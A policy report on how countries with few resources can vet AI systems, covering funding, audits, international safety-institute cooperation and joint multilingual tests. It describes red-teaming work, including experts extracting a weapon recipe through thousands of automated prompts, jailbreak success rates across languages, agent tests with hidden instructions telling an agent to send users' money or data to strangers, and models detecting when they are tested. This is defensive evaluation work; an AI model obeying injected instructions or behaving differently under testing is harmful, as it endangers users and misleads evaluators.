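# Sharing AI Safety Research Across Borders, and How Countries with Few Resources Can Vet AI Systems

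## What vetting an AI system takes and what low-capacity countries lack

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in hospitals, schools and benefits offices, and companies in a handful of countries build most of the advanced ones. Vetting is everything a government does to decide whether to buy, license or use such a system. Officials review others' evidence, run tests, set conditions and monitor the system once people depend on it. A low-capacity country, whatever its population, lacks the staff, money, computing power or model access to evaluate advanced AI by itself. Most countries do, so they have to rely on work done abroad for part of the vetting and do the rest themselves.

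A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, with its own instructions, filters, data and users. Thousands of systems can use the same model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In November 2023, the United Kingdom announced a government testing body to study frontier models, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others have similar bodies. These are usually called safety institutes, though their official names vary, and they cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network").

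### Two questions

A government vetting an AI system needs to find out two things. The first is whether the underlying model is dangerous wherever it is used, because it can help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or can act outside the authority its users gave it. The second is whether the system works safely in the country's language, under its laws, and for the intended users and task.

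Answers to the model question apply fairly well across borders. A model that can plan a network intrusion in London can plan one in Lusaka, so a careful test in one country is useful to the other. Answers to the local question are mostly not useful elsewhere. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) makes the same distinction between "model risks" and "deployment risks". Its examples of deployment risk include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare decisions with no route of appeal, and medical translation in a language that nobody tested. It also cites the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which reported cases of machine translation turning antibiotics into insecticides, an error that no test for weapons knowledge would catch.

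Both questions apply to systems that act on their own. Whether a model tends to exceed its authority depends on the model itself, but how much damage it can then do depends on the permissions a ministry has given it, which only the ministry knows.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test that produces evidence about what a model or system can do or tends to do. Evaluators first state which decision the result will inform and what result would change that decision. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a model whose measurement did not match its stated purpose. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the model, which scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country they do not name. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children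 from their families, because that was the outcome it could predict best. However accurate its predictions, the model missed children whose cases never reached the agency.

Evaluators next need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. A benchmark written for one society can miss what matters in another. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, for instance, covers race, religion, disability and several other categories, but not caste. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how Indian evaluators adapted this benchmark. Before running their first experiment, they checked the question templates by hand, had annotators judge whether each one made sense in India, translated the set into seven languages by machine, had human translators check the results, and devised new metrics.

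Evaluators then need access, which may mean paid queries through a company's interface, records of what happened to the people a system scored, or the model's trained parameters, depending on the purpose. Anyone can download the parameters if the model is open-weight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that outcome data matter more than parameters, and they have a good case on the local question. Their audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate, used 2,874 hospital records from the developer. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the predicted outcome occurred in 67.9 percent of the men and 39.3 percent of the women. The argument is weaker for the model question, because evaluators need to know whether a model would help with weapons before there are any outcomes to count.

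Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability so that a test does not underestimate it. It overlaps with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, and an official who asked only once would have recorded that refusal. It produced a recipe after the experts used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. The same red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

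Human graders are slow, so evaluators often score a model's answers with an LLM judge, which is another language model. The judge may be weak in the language being tested, so people who speak that language have to check a sample of its grades. Poor human labels can also distort the findings, as happened in an audit of speech recognition for Indian users that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite.

Officials can misinterpret a correct number. The child-welfare model had an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. This probability does not reflect how rare separation is or where officials set the alert threshold. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated. Alerts went to the top 5 percent of scores, and at that threshold the model caught 73 percent of separations. Among 100,000 children,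 those figures imply 300 separations, of which the model catches 219 and misses 81. The model also produces about 4,780 alerts for children who were never separated, so roughly one alert in 23 is correct, which a caseworker could not tell from the 0.94 alone.

The last step is follow-up, when someone fixes, restricts or withdraws the system and tests it again after it changes. The British red team sends its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. Eticas delivered the child-welfare audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors do not know whether anyone adopted their recommendations.

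### What is scarce

Specialists are hard to find even for rich governments. The UK institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express, the only source for that figure. Those below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger packages at AI companies. Poorer states compete for the same specialists with less money. Dias describes scarce and expensive training, skilled people leaving for better pay abroad, and certification bodies without the staff to take on AI.

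Funding is harder to compare than the published figures suggest. The May report put the UK institute's funding at £360 million without stating a period. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, put the institute's 2025 grant at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million, so the larger sums look like totals over several years. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

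The official statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 appropriation provides "up to $10,000,000" for the US centre, within at least $55 million for AI work at its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. Members of Congress repeated both figures in April 2026 in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Dias gives $82 million for the US institute in 2025, which cannot be the centre's yearly budget if the congressional figures are right. Her other figures deserve some caution for the same reason, but the gap between her highest and lowest figures is too wide for accounting differences to explain.

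| Body or country | Money | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, before the £120 million of October 2026 | Press (Mint); government announcement (The Straits Times) |
| US centre | Up to $10 million, fiscal 2026 | Congressional statement (Federal Budget IQ) |
| EU | $51 million, 2025 | Dias |
| Canada | $36.5 million, 2025 | Dias |
| Brazil | About $7 million, initial allocation for trust and safety | Dias |
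| India | About $2 million, initial allocation for trust and safety | Dias |

Funding a centre does not guarantee output that other countries can use. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by La Nación, the US centre took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to FedScoop. Until the centre resumes publishing, a foreign ministry that had planned to rely on its reports will get no new ones, even if Congress increases its funding.

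Many of the practitioners Dias interviewed described a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. Three quarters of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, are in the United States, and only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI. Renting processors through Google Cloud costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest. Dias's example of a large evaluation is Stanford's HELM, which measured 30 models on 42 scenarios. It required $38,001 in fees for closed models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. A national agency could afford that once, but repeating it for every new release, in several languages, would be much harder to afford.

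The institutes get access to frontier models largely through voluntary arrangements with the companies, Orembo notes, and countries outside that group rely on evidence produced elsewhere. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

Test data in local languages are scarce in the places that need them most. Estimates for Africa range from 1,500 to 3,000 languages, and India has 22 official ones. Privacy law can make the data even harder to collect or move. Dias describes a Kenyan research centre that had to train models on data kept on local devices, a difficult and costly technique, because data-protection and localisation rules did not allow simpler anonymisation.

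Of the things these countries lack, legal power is the one that money helps least to provide. Most developing countries have no law that requires suppliers to submit to testing. Without one, even a well-funded outsider can fail to get access, as Amnesty International did when it tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match welfare records. Governments may also hesitate to legislate. The EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs, and Dias thinks that countries dependent on foreign aid would find such pressure harder to bear. The UK institute has no regulatory power either, but the UK has regulators that do.

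### Evidence for the gap

Three studies from 2026 examine the gap, each with a different method. Dias combined desk research and consultations with interviews of 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia, including people from civil society, assurance firms and universities. ("Assurance" means assessing and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust.) These interviews are good for revealing obstacles that an outsider would miss, such as the Kenyan data problem, but they can't show how common each obstacle is. People who work in assurance also have reason to want more of it.

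Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published audits of deployed AI systems by outside auditors, whether or not the system's owner had hired them, across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty in ten years, or ten to fifteen on the strictest definition, and none in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, they cite 234 documented algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone and 524 firms that sell assurance in the United Kingdom. The exact count is uncertain because it depends on what one team could find and what it classed as an audit, and the paper categorizes Robot Laura differently in the text and in a table. But outside audits would still be rare in these regions if the true number were three times as high.

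Their explanation, that the gap is fundamentally a funding problem, is more open to dispute. They argue that capacity develops where there is paid demand, and nobody is required to pay. Eticas carried out thirteen lighter assessments of systems in Africa and Asia Pacific, from coffee-yield estimates in Uganda to landslide warnings in Rwanda, and found something worth fixing in each. All thirteen took place because a German development agency chose to fund them. An interviewee in Dias also supports the point, saying that the companies in developing countries that do pay for assurance mostly have foreign clients and do so because of foreign rules.

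Yet the same paper calls state capacity "the binding constraint" in a later section, where agencies lack the capacity to act on what early-warning systems report. It also attributes the low cost of these assessments to the several hundred that Eticas had already done. A funder paid for an experienced outside team, which is quicker than building a local one but leaves the country with less expertise of its own. The paper recommends that funders require audits, and the people who wrote it have an interest in that because they run an auditing organisation. Its argument still holds up reasonably well for the local question, because a clause in a loan or a contract could soon produce many more evaluations. The model question requires processors, elicitation specialists and a company's consent, which a loan clause does not supply.

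The widest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. It uses public evidence on 130 yes-or-no items, grouped into 22 indicators, to place each country in one of five tiers on every indicator. Governments have found it easier to create offices and strategies than to test AI systems. Countries reached the top two tiers, which the report calls "relatively stable arrangements", in 51 percent of assessments on institutions and organisation, but in only 34 percent on technical safety and evaluation and 27 percent on accountability. Only 5 of the 24 had stable arrangements for controlling how risky systems are deployed, and only 6 for reporting incidents.

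High-income countries did better overall. Upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group performed at similar levels, though the poorest group was weaker on technical evaluation. That group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which are too few and too different to represent poor countries in general. The method also credits a country with what its companies and universities publish, so a country that hosts large AI developers can look more capable than its government is. Where the researchers found no public document, they recorded a "no". The writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, including Beijing's safety institute, and China is one of the countries assessed. The study gives no overall scores or rankings, which limits the harm any bias could do.

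### Whether safety institutes look in the wrong place

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also claim that safety institutes study frontier models and so miss the harm from systems already in use. Official descriptions support much of this claim. The UK institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The US centre's focus areas, in slides from NIST (2026), concern the adoption and security of American AI and competition with China. Neither description mentions welfare scoring or hospital alerts.

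The paper's claim that none of the institutes is designed to look at systems in use goes too far. *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), written when Kyle was the responsible British minister, includes fraud and child sexual abuse in the UK institute's focus, and criminals already use AI for both. The institutes' joint tests have also measured how models behave in languages other than English. The paper supports its claim with the International AI Safety Report, which it treats as the Network's own output, but independent experts wrote that report.

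A better defence of the institutes is that they share the work with others. In a May 2026 parliamentary exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described three separate efforts: the institute, a commercial assurance sector, and regulation "at the point of use". Under that plan, the institute examines the model, while regulators and auditors examine its local use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard concede that richer countries have these other layers. Their complaint is strongest where the layers are missing, because a government that copies only the institute gets a body that doesn't examine the system its benefits office uses. A low-capacity country can use an institute's findings on the model and still know nothing about the local system it needs to vet.

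### Why population misleads

Singapore has only about six million people, but it is not a low-capacity country. It has a safety institute, and it opened a sandbox for evaluating generative AI in 2023. Its AI Verify Foundation maintains a catalogue of language-model tests that covers toxicity, bias, medicine, law, finance, offensive cyber capabilities and weapons acquisition, so it addresses both vetting questions. The catalogue does not prove that anyone in Singapore has run every test in it, but few governments of any size have produced one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count Kenya and Singapore as the Network's two members from the Global South, while Dias, who classifies countries by level of development, counts only Kenya.

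Population is a poor guide to a country's capacity to vet AI systems or its spending on that work. Kenya has many times Singapore's population and belongs to the same Network, but Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, writes that it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. She would rather see African states pool their experts in a regional institute than each build their own. Brazil has more than 200 million people and, according to Dias, an initial allocation of about $7 million. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom but gives its centre roughly an eighth as much money.

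A country may also be better able to answer one of the two questions than the other. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires worked backwards from the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, and found contaminated training data and a biased database. A university group in Chile has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021. Neither group needed a frontier model or a large computing budget. A government with a few such people can examine its own benefits software but may still be unable to find out what the chatbot its civil servants use could help an attacker do.

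## How safety research and warnings pass between countries

A ministry that cannot test a frontier model can still learn from people who have tested it. Published research, test results, test sets, testing software, trained staff and warnings about incidents can all cross borders. Most of the research and software is free to anyone. Testers share dangerous test sets and details of unfixed weaknesses with only a few trusted recipients, if at all, and most low-capacity countries are not among them.

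### The Network

The safety institutes exchange methods through the Network, which ten members set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they adopted the present name and met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They now focus more narrowly on the science of evaluation, meaning how to measure what a model can do and report the result so that others can use it, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK is coordinating the Network in 2026.

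The Network's members do not all want the same thing from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US centre with founding the Network and says the centre seeks practices there that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British post about the same meeting discusses trust and adoption instead. Governments with such different aims can probably agree more easily on how to measure a model than on how much risk to accept.

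In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, where they completed their first guide for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists short papers by individual institutes. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when time and money are short. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

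A government outside the Network can read all of this, but it has no right to what members tell one another in private. Even members may not hear everything. Kenya, for example, is a member, but that does not guarantee it access to a British red team's findings. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes, which have frontier companies in their jurisdictions, should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. After the San Diego meeting, what to share was still one of the members' open questions.

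### Published research

Researchers publish far more on AI safety than a ministry without specialists could follow, so summaries matter. The main one is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments asked for at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government that objects to a finding cannot remove it.

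Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all have nominees on the panel. A government needs few resources to nominate one capable person, who then reads the evidence before publication and can object to it.

Officials can use the executive summary and glossary without technical training. They can learn, for instance, that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A purchasing officer can then ask a supplier how its testers dealt with this problem. However, the report makes no policy recommendations, and a health ministry cannot use it to find out whether a particular chatbot is safe for patients. The 2026 edition concentrates on frontier AI risks and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, so it is less useful for questions about local use.

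A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition appeared two months before Anthropic held back its Mythos model. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out in July, covers that model's hacking abilities. It is an agenda for future research. The organisers based a draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and similar agendas, sent it to a steering committee and the attendees of a two-day meeting in Singapore in May, and revised it several times in response to comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes.

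American and Chinese companies rarely contribute to the same safety document. Both did here, so a ministry can take the result as a fair guide to what specialists on both sides worry about. But it shouldn't read too much into the word "consensus", because the contributors had chosen to attend a safety meeting and many of the priorities are broad enough that few researchers would object to them.

The part written for policymakers sorts the priorities into seven areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and consumer protection, and explains the technical terms. It is most useful for separating problems that need new research from problems that need action. On AI-generated child abuse images, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and blame the remaining harm on a lack of common standards and adoption. A ministry could require suppliers to use existing detection tools without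 waiting for new research. Open-weight models are a harder case because users can remove most safeguards after release, which no purchasing condition can prevent.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, keeping records that people can audit, and making sure someone can interrupt it. An official could put these to a supplier as questions. Judging the answers takes more skill, especially for systems in which many agents interact, where, according to the report, practice is still immature.

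### Test results

Readers need some knowledge of statistics to use test results from companies, safety institutes and independent evaluators. The Canadian institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with different questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74 to 89 percent. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better, and a ministry that chose it on score alone could be relying on a chance difference.

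The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold whatever would help an attacker, such as a full account of how a red team got past a model's safeguards.

Companies have proposed something similar for tests of a model's biological knowledge, which could help someone make a weapon. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes three levels of disclosure.

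| Who may see it | What they would normally receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific field, general method, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed account of how an attack could unfold, full methods, detailed interpretation, how testers raised the model's performance |
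| Those who must act on it, such as the developer, the deployer and national security bodies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

The public version is still quite useful. A ministry would learn how a model scored, how people did on the same tasks if any took part, what level of risk the evaluators assigned before and after safeguards, and what the test could not show. It could use that to rule a model out or limit who may use it. But it could not repeat the test or check the detailed method for mistakes, so it would have to trust the evaluators. That is a good reason to insist on the Canadian rule about conflicts of interest.

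The public version can also mislead by omission. The Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models. For a model already on the market, one passage of its guidance favours naming the model so that outside experts can respond, but another would keep a serious weakness unpublished. Officials who find no bad news about a product therefore cannot assume that it passed its evaluation.

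The Forum would let testers tell more people about a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A government ministry that runs a system built on the model may be able to hear sooner, because the Forum's list of people who may need to know includes deployers, and the ministry can argue that it is one. Its argument would be stronger if the purchase contract named it as a deployer.

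Commercial secrecy complicates sharing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides of an outside test need privacy. A company wants to keep its model and methods from competitors, and evaluators want to keep their questions from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to answer them. Current arrangements protect evaluators less well than companies. The Forum's tiers cover both proprietary and dangerous material, whereas the Canadian list of what to withhold has no commercial category. When a company's report has a gap, outsiders often can't tell whether the company withheld the information for public safety or for commercial reasons.

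### Test sets and software

A published test set soon loses its value because developers collect text from the internet to train new models, and the questions end up in the training data. The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators keep a large share of each set private, and that members of the Network are well placed to hold it. For sets that contain knowledge about weapons or hacking, it suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples, and share the actual questions only with vetted recipients who need them.

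A foreign ministry can download the public part and run it, but the scores may be too high for any model that was trained on the questions. The ministry also needs people who can judge whether the questions make sense locally, as the Indian evaluators did with the bias benchmark.

Low-capacity countries can help test models in many languages. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that this testing takes linguistic and cultural knowledge from many places, which makes it a good subject for global cooperation. A university in Kigali or Dhaka could write and check questions that no laboratory in London could produce by itself. It would be wise to keep some of these questions private, for the same reason the institutes do.

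Software is the easiest thing to share. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. An evaluator supplies the questions, the instructions for the model and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the questions through the model, scores the answers and keeps a record for people to check. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes Project Moonshot, which combines benchmarks with red-teaming for products built on language models. The Network used both tools in its pilot joint test. Bucknall and colleagues think general frameworks like these probably reveal nothing sensitive.

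A receiving country needs a programmer who can install the tool and connect it to the AI system, and someone who can tell a meaningful result from a faulty run. It also has to pay for the model's answers. The country still needs good test questions, and it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the tool helps most with products a ministry can already use.

### Staff and bilateral agreements

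Much of what evaluators know is hard to write down, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that a model cannot do something, so people pass it on by working together. In May 2026 the UK and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes plans to share findings on what AI systems can do, do joint research, develop good testing practice and exchange staff between the UK institute and a newly created Australian one. The agreement builds on a 2024 MoU on online safety, which covered illegal content and child protection.

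Countries can also fund research together. Canada's AI safety institute signed a $1 million partnership with its British counterpart in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

These arrangements favour countries that already have some capacity. Australia had to create an institute before it had evaluators to exchange. ITPro reports that the UK institute's other agreements are with research bodies in the world's major economies. A country with two or three specialists would gain more from a placement in London than Australia does, but it would have nobody to do their work while they were away, and it might then lose them to better-paid jobs. A short visit by British evaluators would carry less of that risk.

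### What rivals can share

National security and rivalry limit sharing even when a company would allow it. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers when rival states do safety research together. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, or expose secrets outside AI, such as weak points in a power grid. A partner could also use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both sides then rely on.

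They then consider how far each danger applies to four kinds of work. Writing common protocols carries little risk, because the parties mostly record what they all already know. Verification, which means checking a claim someone has already made, is also fairly safe. Two states could develop a way to confirm how much computing power went into training a model without learning how to train a better one, although inspectors in a data centre might see things its owner would rather hide. Shared infrastructure is riskier, since processors bought for safety research can also train dangerous models.

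Evaluations are difficult to share mainly because of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A government that shares its best elicitation methods may also be giving others a way to improve their models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers and is now part of how some products work. Tests of hacking skills can also reveal what the testers know about their own country's defences. Tests for false or biased answers carry far less risk of either kind, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on them.

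This ranking comes from argument, not measurement, and none of the 22 people who wrote the paper worked at a Chinese institution. Some past cooperation supports their view. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each side wanted the other to have such locks. American and Chinese researchers also write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, even though their governments cooperate much less. The Singapore Consensus cites the same paper but is more optimistic, and includes some risk evaluations among the subjects on which competitors lose little by cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues did not rule those out, but rated evaluations as harder to share than protocols or verification.

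Governments can most safely share tests for bias, falsehood and performance in different languages, which help with the local question. They are most reluctant to share detailed work on weapons and hacking, which bears on the model question. Low-capacity countries are least able to do this work themselves, so they will often receive its conclusions without the evidence. Politics may limit sharing further. An Australian minister presented the MoU with the UK as cooperation among democracies, so a government close to a rival power may be left out of such exchanges even if it poses no threat.

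### Incident warnings

A warning that a product has failed elsewhere takes less technical skill to use than anything else on the list. The ministry that receives it has to know which AI systems it runs and which models they use, and it needs someone with the authority to switch those systems off. Many governments would first have to draw up an inventory of their systems and models.

Countries have difficulty getting warnings about AI failures. Anyone can consult the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the independent AI Incident Database, but both depend on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they miss whatever companies and governments keep to themselves. They probably also miss many failures in places with few technology reporters. Countries have no common definition of an AI incident, which makes it hard to combine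 their records or to decide what developers should report and to whom.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting in Paris to improve several of these flows at once. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, copy on Government.nl), the signatories commit to a common framework, building on existing ones, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They give the Network a role in making methods and results easier to compare and obtain across regions.

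The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, but they promise only to explore whether a mechanism for doing so would help. Developers agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut a model down.

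Published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch copy of 10 November lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

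CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told reporters that the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The text contains no deadlines or penalties and provides no body to check compliance. The signatories do not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, so a company could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. Developers promise to follow safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, which means little in a country without one.

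The promise to publish still has some value, because outsiders can check whether a repository exists and what it contains. Sierra Leone, which is not in the Network, could read test results in a standard format, but so could neighbours that had signed nothing. Signing would give Sierra Leone an advantage over them if the states set up a private channel for incident warnings and let every signatory use it, which they have not yet agreed to do.

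## What the joint tests by national institutes found

The Network's members have tested AI models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, mainly to learn how to test. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the July exercise as an effort to improve methods, not to rank models. Companies have since replaced the models, so the scores are now less useful than the lessons about testing. Results varied with the language, who graded the answers and sometimes the settings.

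The November 2024 exercise was a pilot. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary of the July 2025 exercise, reports that one lesson from the earlier exercises was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". So two institutes that set up the same test slightly differently may reach different conclusions about the same model.

Nine of the Network's ten members took part in both later exercises. The United States is not on either list of participants, although the cybersecurity tests used its centre's version of one benchmark.

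| Exercise | Models | Languages | Size | Hazards | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | Privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking | Humans and one LLM judge |
| July 2025, leakage and fraud | One larger closed model, one smaller open-weight model | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Leakage of sensitive information, fraud | Humans and two LLM judges |
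| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two open models | Not compared | 119 tasks, usually ten attempts at each | Hacking ability | Whether the agent found a hidden text |

### Safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when people write to it in a language other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The two models tested date from 2024, and the team did not disclose which model received which scores.

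The prompts came from three public benchmarks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied 400 on crime, privacy and intellectual property, and a Japanese set supplied 48 on privacy. The remaining 251, adapted from a set by Meta, tested jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its instructions or safeguards. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm. For jailbreaking, graders asked a specific question about each answer, such as whether the model had revealed a password. If a human and the automated judge gave different grades, the human's grade counted.

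The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Translators left code, ciphers, numerals and most proper names unchanged, and kept technical terms in English unless an official local term existed. These rules kept the sets comparable but produced some odd prompts. Farsi is written from right to left, for instance, so English words in the middle of a sentence can scramble it. In one Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Cantonese, because the grader applied Canadian law and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

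Graders accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's across languages. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese lagged, as did Kiswahili, so having many speakers did not guarantee that a language was well protected.

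The gap between English and other languages depended on the hazard. In most languages, protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. The Japanese team found that attacks succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English on one model, and 33 and 23 percent on the other. In the Korean and English tests, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 percent on one model and 14 percent on the other.

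Averages can hide such differences. The models' overall results in French and English differed by only about one percentage point, but the models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions. Coverage also varied by language. None of the 148 Cantonese and 248 Farsi prompts used by Canada's team tested jailbreaking, so a simple average would overstate the models' safety in both languages.

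Some answers passed only because the model had misunderstood the request. Telugu answers were sometimes too garbled to do harm, and one model answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. A more fluent model might understand the same request and comply, so a garbled answer is poor evidence of safety.

### Agents that handle private data and money

In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as email and payment services, and set them tasks. The members added Hindi to the list of languages and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

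In 93 of the 156 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In another 38, the user's request was harmless, but something the agent read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not act on the instruction. The last 25 tasks were harmless requests that could go wrong, such as sending a document to a person who shares a name with someone else. To pass, the agent had to finish the job safely or ask for clarification.

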